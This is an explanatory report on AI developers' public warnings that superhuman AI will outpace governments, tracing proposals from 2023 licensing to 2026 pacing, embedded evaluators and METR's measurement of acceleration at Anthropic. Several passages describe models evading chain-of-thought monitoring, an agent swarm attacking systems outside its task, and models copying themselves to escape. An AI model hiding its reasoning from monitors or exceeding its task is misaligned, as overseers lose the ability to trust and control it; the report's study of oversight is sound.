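# AI developers' public warnings that superhuman AI will outpace governments, and whether they signal a race

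## Who is warning, and how the warnings began

Since OpenAI's founding in 2015, leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have told the public and legislators that the technology could do grave harm and that governments may not be ready for it. The main companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Each is a frontier developer, meaning it trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A company that only uses another developer's model, such as a bank that rents OpenAI's to answer customers' questions, is not a frontier developer.

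Most of the warnings concern AI that outperforms people. Superhuman AI beats the best people at some task, as chess programs have done since the 1990s. Superintelligence would beat them at virtually all intellectual tasks, so one system could out-argue the best lawyers and design better drugs than the best chemists. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is less capable than superintelligence. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI might lead to superintelligence quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. For instance, a model that finds a cheaper way to train models helps its developers train a better one, which can then find further savings.

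### Who pays for the work

Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Google and Meta can pay for these with advertising revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade investors to fund theirs.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and others (OpenAI, 2015). It later added a for-profit subsidiary. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that the nonprofit controlled this subsidiary, that binding commitments capped what investors and employees could earn, and that Microsoft was investing billions of dollars. OpenAI had explained the cap as a safety measure in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from early 2023. Without the cap, the company might try to capture value without bound and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

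OpenAI restructured to remove the cap on investors' profits after raising $6.6 billion in late 2024. Under the terms of that deal, the money would have turned into debt if the company had not done so (Fortune, 2026). By early February 2026, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, OpenAI's value had passed $500 billion, up from $300 billion the previous March. The company was in talks with SoftBank for another $30 billion and could receive up to $60 billion more from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft combined.

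Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and at least nine colleagues to form Anthropic, which raised $124 million in 2021. The lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind two of the open letters described below, so the warnings and frontier AI development shared some financial backing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

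### Why such a warning is odd

In May 2023 Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them" (Senate Judiciary Committee, official record, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, because admitting them can frighten customers, invite new rules and be used against the company in lawsuits. Cigarette makers, for example, denied for decades that smoking caused cancer.

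AI developers may believe their warnings and also benefit from them. A product dangerous enough to alarm the Senate sounds powerful to buyers, and strict rules can hurt small rivals more than large incumbents. A large company could easily absorb the cost of a licence that required $10 million a year in paperwork, but a start-up would go out of business. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

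The warnings may point to a race, in which each developer or country moves faster than it thinks safe because it expects its rivals to do the same. Two drug makers are in a race if each would prefer a longer trial but cuts it short for fear that the other will. A chief executive could believe a warning, profit from it and spur on a competitor by giving it. The speaker's beliefs, the speaker's gains and the warning's effects therefore require separate evidence.

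A statement alone is weak evidence that the speaker believes it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. For example, any airline can say that safety comes first. A costly signal is an act or statement that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. An airline sends one when it grounds its own profitable fleet over a fault that no regulator has noticed.

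### The founding promises

OpenAI's first public statement already contained a mild warning. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used ...". They asked nothing of governments and offered OpenAI itself as the remedy, a leading laboratory that did not need to make money. In the press release as reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they hoped AI would spread as broadly "as is possible safely". The phrase on OpenAI's own page is now "as possible".

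The charter that followed in 2018 was more specific about the danger. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because it believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. The two promises are in tension, because staying at the cutting edge requires OpenAI to keep up with its fastest competitor.

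Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They compared AI's likely impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, thought it might begin within a decade, and wrote, "we aren't confident it will go well". They conceded that nearly everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so".

They hoped for a race to the top, in which competition raises safety standards. For example, one laboratory might publish its test results, leading customers to demand the same from the others. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each laboratory halves its testing time to match a rival's release date.

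### Spring and summer 2023

The first warning to reach a mass audience came from outside the leading companies. On 22 March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories warned of machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and a race that was already out of control. They asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computation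 they used, and the signatories replied that this point had already come.

Musk signed, as did Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. When Kahn (2023) covered the letter for Fortune in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented, and an Anthropic spokesperson said only that the debate was helpful. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspected that the letter would feed hype and benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed, and Musk announced xAI that July.

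Altman explained his own refusal on 16 May, in the hearing at which Durbin spoke. Asked about a six-month halt, he said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but that safety tests mattered more than a calendar date. He also said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

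Altman asked for a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. It would set tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether the model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. These auditors would work from outside the developer. An embedded evaluator, an idea that became prominent later, is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and training processes, much as some bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise. Altman also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for global rules.

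Altman qualified his proposal in two ways that bear on his motives. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for future systems approaching AGI, not for what models could do in 2023, so OpenAI was asking for strict control of products it did not yet sell. He also said that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source projects should have room to work. A company trying to shut out small rivals would not be expected to ask for this, although small firms would still need a licence to reach the frontier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, supported an agency but warned of the risk of regulatory capture. Senator Josh Hawley thought such agencies were usually captured. The industry was divided, as IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of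 AI.

The senators largely accepted that they were slow. Peter Welch wanted an agency because he had concluded that "it's impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology". Reporting on the hearing, Fortune (2023) found no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules like those European lawmakers were preparing.

Six days later, Altman and two co-founders went further in OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed an international inspectorate and suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit yearly growth in frontier AI capability. This is an early form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow without halting development. A pacing rule might,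 for example, have developers increase the computing power behind their largest models by no more than half each year. The founders did not offer to adopt a limit alone. They argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, "so we have to get it right".

The Center for AI Safety published the shortest of the warnings on 30 May. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority beside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed it, and the page now also lists two co-founders of xAI. The center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement contains no request for a law, an agency or a pause, so executives could endorse it without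 changing anything they were doing. That helps to explain why it won signatures from executives who had stayed away from the March letter.

Amodei testified before the Senate on 25 July, four days after seven AI companies announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) called the speed of progress the single most important thing to understand about AI. He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplied together, those figures imply growth of roughly six to twenty times a year.

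Amodei used that trend to make a prediction about biological weapons. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the hard-to-find steps in making one. They found that existing systems could fill in some of the steps, but unreliably. Amodei warned of a substantial risk that in two to three years AI would fill in all of them if nobody built safeguards. He gave the findings only in broad outline and offered senators private briefings. This was prudent given the subject, but it meant the public had to take the central evidence on trust.

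Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply of chips and the trained models themselves, to require safety tests before release, and to fund the young science of testing. He accepted that strict tests might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. Congress did not require the tests. Amodei defended Anthropic's decision to build AI by arguing that the benefits would be profound, that research at the frontier was the best way to find safeguards, and that adversaries would have AI instead if the United States gave it up. He and OpenAI's founders thus both defended their work partly by pointing to what others would do if they stopped, which is how people in a race reason.

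### From "oversight" to "winning"

The companies kept warning through the end of 2023. In November, Amodei told a summit in Britain that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold a year (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He gave this growth as a reason for Anthropic's new policy of tying its safeguards to its models' abilities.

In 2023, Altman testified at a Senate hearing called "Oversight of A.I." In May 2025, he appeared at one called "Winning the AI Race" (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*). Senators choose the titles of hearings, so the new title reflects Congress's priorities more than Altman's, but companies were now making their case to legislators who put the race first.

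The most sweeping demand of the period again came from outside the companies. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The organisers feared mass unemployment and the loss of freedom, dignity and human control. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, among them Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. The total later passed 134,000. No ban followed, and within four months OpenAI was negotiating the investments described above.

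By then the dates in the earlier warnings were approaching. In 2023 Altman had told Hirono that AGI "may take a long time", and OpenAI's founders had written of the next ten years. Amodei's period of two to three years would end between July 2025 and July 2026. In early 2026 the developers' leaders began to warn less about hypothetical future systems and more about systems their own companies were developing.

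## What the developers said in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wanted governments to start with laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. By the end of November he wanted an agency that could stop a company from training a model. Anthropic and OpenAI published most of that year's warnings, and rivals openly supported several of them.

Amodei published his first essay of the year, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), on 26 January. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. On 10 June Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal on model testing that it promised to support with money. In July, employees of competing companies issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures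 by the 29th.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published another warning, *An Alien Mind* (2026), on 6 September, and Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Amodei within hours. Altman then set out his own terms, which Kanchwala reported on 14 September in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

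These statements mix claims about speed, oversight and competition with requests, and a reader can accept one part without the rest. For example, someone might agree that AI is accelerating and still think that Congress can cope.

| Statement | Speed | What overseers cannot do in time | Competitive pressure | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | AI may build its own successor within one to two years | Institutions may be too immature to handle the power | The prize is too valuable for competitors to restrain themselves | Transparency laws first; chip export controls; limits on AI surveillance |
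| Amodei, June | AI could match "a country of geniuses" if trends hold for a year or two | Congress can take years to act; early measures are at least a year behind | Mainly between democracies and authoritarian states | Mandatory outside tests and a government power to block release |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Leading companies may be close to automating AI research | The world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier | Companies and countries are under pressure not to slow alone | US support for an international effort to build those tools |
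| Pachocki, 6 September | Progress could continue into recursive self-improvement | Nobody is prepared, and developers are losing a main way to monitor models | Automating research is the only way to stay at the frontier | Voluntary slowdowns, then mandatory safety standards and international coordination |
| Amodei, 12 September | Progress has been drastically faster since about the summer | Self-improvement could outrun understanding and control | Commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom | Embedded evaluators, democratic coordination, global coordination |
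| Altman, September, as reported by Kanchwala | Progress is rapid and will stay so | Older company safety policies dealt mainly with finished models | Competition cannot justify recklessness | Independent auditors and shared standards, without waiting for a law |
| Amodei, 30 November | AI is passing human ability in one field after another | Developers cannot steer safely at full speed | Leading helps a company raise standards but accelerates the field | Five principles for legislation |
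| OpenAI, 30 November | Superintelligence is the next prospect | No claim about governments; people may lose the ability to monitor models | Cautious developers could fall behind without shared rules | Shared limits on capability, which loosen as safeguards improve |

### How fast AI is moving

In January Amodei wrote about "powerful AI", which he defined as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has every tool available to a person working at a computer. He thought AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation autonomously, which would put the date between January 2027 and January 2028. In June he gave a similar range for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of powerful AI working together. That forecast depended on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more capable as developers train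 them with more computing power.

By September Amodei was writing that AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI research is fully automated. Parekh distinguishes three stages: in the first, people run the research with AI's help; in the second, AI does most of the work under supervision; and in the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with nobody involved. He places the industry in the second stage. Amodei's January forecast was about the third, so it can still turn out wrong even if he is right about the acceleration.

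Pachocki expected the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the previous three. He based this on "internal results" that he did not describe, so outsiders had to trust him or look for evidence elsewhere. The July signatories were more cautious, writing that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that nobody could predict exactly how much this would speed up progress.

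Amodei made his most testable prediction in September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts his deadline between March and September 2027. A year without such an attack would not disprove the prediction, because it is about what a swarm could do if it were misaligned.

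### Who cannot keep up

The June essay contains the clearest claim that AI is outpacing governments. Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the country of geniuses in that time. His main evidence of danger was one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that frontier AI posed serious risks to cybersecurity.

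Amodei also thought slow government could hold back AI's benefits. US and European regulators typically take seven to eight years to approve a drug, and he expected AI to produce far more candidates than they could handle. He wanted faster approval for many of the products that AI helps to invent, but stricter rules for AI models themselves. He worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and he proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

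Pachocki said that developers themselves are losing the ability to see what their models are doing. Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this text during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Staff can then read the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

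Pachocki said this method works less well with each advance. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down. He hoped new methods could help, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. Even if Congress acted faster, inspectors would still need a reliable way to examine the models.

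### Pressure from competitors

According to Quartz, Amodei thought in January that the prize was too attractive for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. The July signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called the situation a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

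Pachocki said this pressure leads OpenAI to direct its research towards recursive self-improvement, which the company believes is the only way to remain at the frontier. His account comes close to describing a race, and he stressed that he was not endorsing a great acceleration as the right choice for researchers collectively.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was less willing to accept that this course was forced. In a post also called *An Alien Mind* (2026), he pointed out that OpenAI chooses which abilities to develop. Pachocki had written that the company could improve its models at mathematics research but gave this less priority than self-improvement and automated safety research. Mowshowitz would have preferred the opposite choice, though he too thought competition pushed companies away from it.

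Amodei's answer to competition is still the race to the top, and in *Part 2* he described how he tries to start one. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few such messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admitted that this works best for the leading company and that leading "also accelerates the field". A developer following his strategy therefore has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to stay ahead.

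Altman said publicly in September that safety had to determine OpenAI's speed, whatever the business pressure, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He also warned of a single person or company using an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. In October he told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

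### From transparency to pacing

Amodei asked for more as the year went on. In January he wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Developers would have to publish their safety practices, and lawmakers could use what they learned to write stricter rules if the evidence justified them. Lawfare noted that he wanted the search for evidence to be honest enough to recognize a lack of danger as well, and wanted the rules to spare smaller companies that were not at the frontier.

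By June, Amodei thought the evidence now existed. He proposed a system based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release, but only over those four risks and with protections against political favouritism. He added that AI might eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that this system would then be too weak.

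None of these measures would directly limit how quickly developers could improve their models. The July signatories, however, asked the US government to back international work on ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down now, which may explain why senior people from rival companies signed. They included Pachocki, Amodei, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

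In September Amodei asked for a slowdown and proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would embed evaluators from an outside group such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei considered them essential for verifying any promise to slow down. For example, if two rivals agreed to hold back a model until they had fixed a fault, evaluators inside each company could confirm that work had stopped without either company showing the other its secrets.

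Developers in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected parts of this to need government support because such agreements can raise legal problems. For instance, competition law generally restricts deals in which rivals agree to produce less. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, although it would be difficult to check that they complied. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in order. In *Part 2*, he named China as the main partner for international coordination and said US export controls on chips would remain in place.

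### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei turned this plan into an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it, because a model can misbehave or be stolen before release. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the other checks. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run or a release, but only through a defined process, so that officials could not make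 arbitrary decisions in secret. Evaluators embedded in each company would check that its safety practices worked as described.

The speed limit, the newest idea, would make a developer wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days voluntarily, according to Parekh. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company could complete at most four to six such cycles a year, even if the research itself took no time. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Under Anthropic's version, staff can use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, which gives safety research a short head start.

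A qualified agency would pace the frontier as a whole by setting capability thresholds. It would block the training or release of any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security. In September Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power that companies use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer, whereas a cap would only slow them down. Parekh says the combined powers are close to a licence to train. They resemble those of the licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

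Amodei also opposed two protections that a company might want from such a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

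### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, because developers could have done little with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct, and he thought an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

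The acceleration he had seen since the summer changed his mind about urgency, as did an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. He considered the incident a warning for every developer because Anthropic and others had seen similar but milder ones.

His argument is more convincing for technical research than for government. The 2023 signatories had also asked for new rules and regulators, and officials could have set these up during a pause without better models to study. More than three years later, Amodei and the other July signatories wrote that the world still lacked the tools for pacing. In September, he also argued for more time because the public needed to deliberate about AI, a reason that applied in 2023 as well.

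Amodei gave a partial answer in his June essay. He wrote that he had not wanted strict laws earlier because rules written before the risks were clear could have missed the real dangers. He cited Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, in which minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort. This is a good reason not to write detailed safety rules too early, but a weaker reason not to train inspectors or learn to track computing power, which would be useful against many different risks.

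His position has also changed less than it appears. He told the Senate in 2023 that strict testing might slow AI substantially and that this might be necessary. In *Part 2* he still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believed developers could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this was possible.

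### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The two executives wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and they wanted every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

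OpenAI suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely words. If it gives each a one-in-five chance, its perplexity is 5, so a lower score is better. Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's own scores eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

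Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing power. A METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right choice. The score describes a model before it is trained to reason and carry out tasks, so two models with the same perplexity could have quite different abilities. OpenAI also wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which a perplexity score cannot determine.

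Constantin found that OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the principle would commit developers to stop in some circumstances. But without a numerical limit or anyone to check compliance, nobody could yet tell whether a company had complied.

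### Law, voluntary limits and acting alone

Amodei relied most on law. His June and November proposals would both let a public authority overrule a developer. Pachocki also wanted mandatory standards, but he left open whether auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them, and he hoped for voluntary slowdowns in the meantime. The July signatories wanted government help to build the tools for pacing. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

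Altman put more weight on voluntary action. Kanchwala reported that he welcomed a federal framework but did not think companies needed to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before they began to earn the public's confidence. Altman said OpenAI already wrote a safety case before any major training run likely to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a step is safe. He and Amodei were partly discussing different measures, since a company can write a safety case or admit an auditor alone, but a joint limit on speed requires an agreement among rivals. Altman did see a need for governments internationally, and that month he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards among countries. Parekh, however, found no role for government and no means of enforcement in OpenAI's November statement.

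Both companies offered some restraint without waiting for rivals. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and Altman and Brockman later said the company had paused work on its most capable models in September. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and in November he announced the 14-day wait and a delay to the company's next model. But OpenAI decides for itself what is "needed", and Amodei described Anthropic's November measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Neither company promised to stay slow if its competitors sped up.

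### Developers that warned less

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI played a smaller part in the year's warnings. Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's September plan, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also records Musk's favourable response. Supporting another company's plan commits a chief executive to less than publishing terms that outsiders can use to judge his own company. Of the twenty people listed at the head of *Pacing the Frontier*, four work at Google or Google DeepMind, three at Meta and none at xAI. Amodei is the only chief executive of a frontier developer among them.

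Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote one of the stronger comments on the July statement. He thought the frontier laboratories were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence, and that society might not be ready. He commented in a personal capacity, so this is not evidence that Meta shared his view or would slow its work.

The warnings themselves were also partly optimistic. Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and OpenAI's stated priorities include a personal AGI for everyone. Others in the industry thought the warnings did harm. In June Amodei complained that it had become popular in the industry to say that AI needed "better marketing", and replied that people were worried because the risks were real. According to Parekh, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, openly disagreed with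 the September call to slow down. Nvidia supplies the frontier developers and sells more chips when they build faster.

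## Is AI moving faster than law and oversight?

The 2026 warnings relied heavily on data that only the developers held. Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures in September, and in November an outside team reported on what it had seen inside Anthropic. The new evidence makes it likely that frontier AI development has sped up, though by how much is uncertain. Whether governments can keep up also depends on what overseers can see and how long a law takes to start working.

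### Measuring the pace at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that Amodei had named as a possible source of embedded evaluators, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. Its staff reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free during the work.

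METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes a set of tests, have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. The finding may not extend to tasks that are not well specified, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

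The estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original to merge many tests into one score, since a single test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reproduces METR's chart of the scores, which shows the yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025. METR therefore estimated that progress became about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

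The result depends on how METR did the calculation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that the multiple ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

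The result also depends on whether the calculation includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise steady trend. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included, so an official who followed every public release would have had good reason to think that little had changed.

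METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Readers cannot check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up research would help a rival. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

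Epoch AI looked for acceleration in public data by fitting several curves to past scores and testing which best predicted held-back results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including its own index and METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch attributed the change to models that write out a chain of thought. This supports the claim that AI has been improving faster, but it also shows that a new training method can accelerate progress without AI taking over the research.

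### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic had already estimated how much AI was speeding it up in a risk report that August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

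In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public wording made the acceleration sound smaller than its own numbers suggested, so legislators who relied on the August report would have underestimated how close the company was to that threshold.

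### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra treats progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms, which get more from the same chips. If each contributes one unit of growth a year, the total is two. Reaching four units without faster growth in compute requires three from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must triple. The multiple changes if the shares are less even, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

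Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives a simple formula:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

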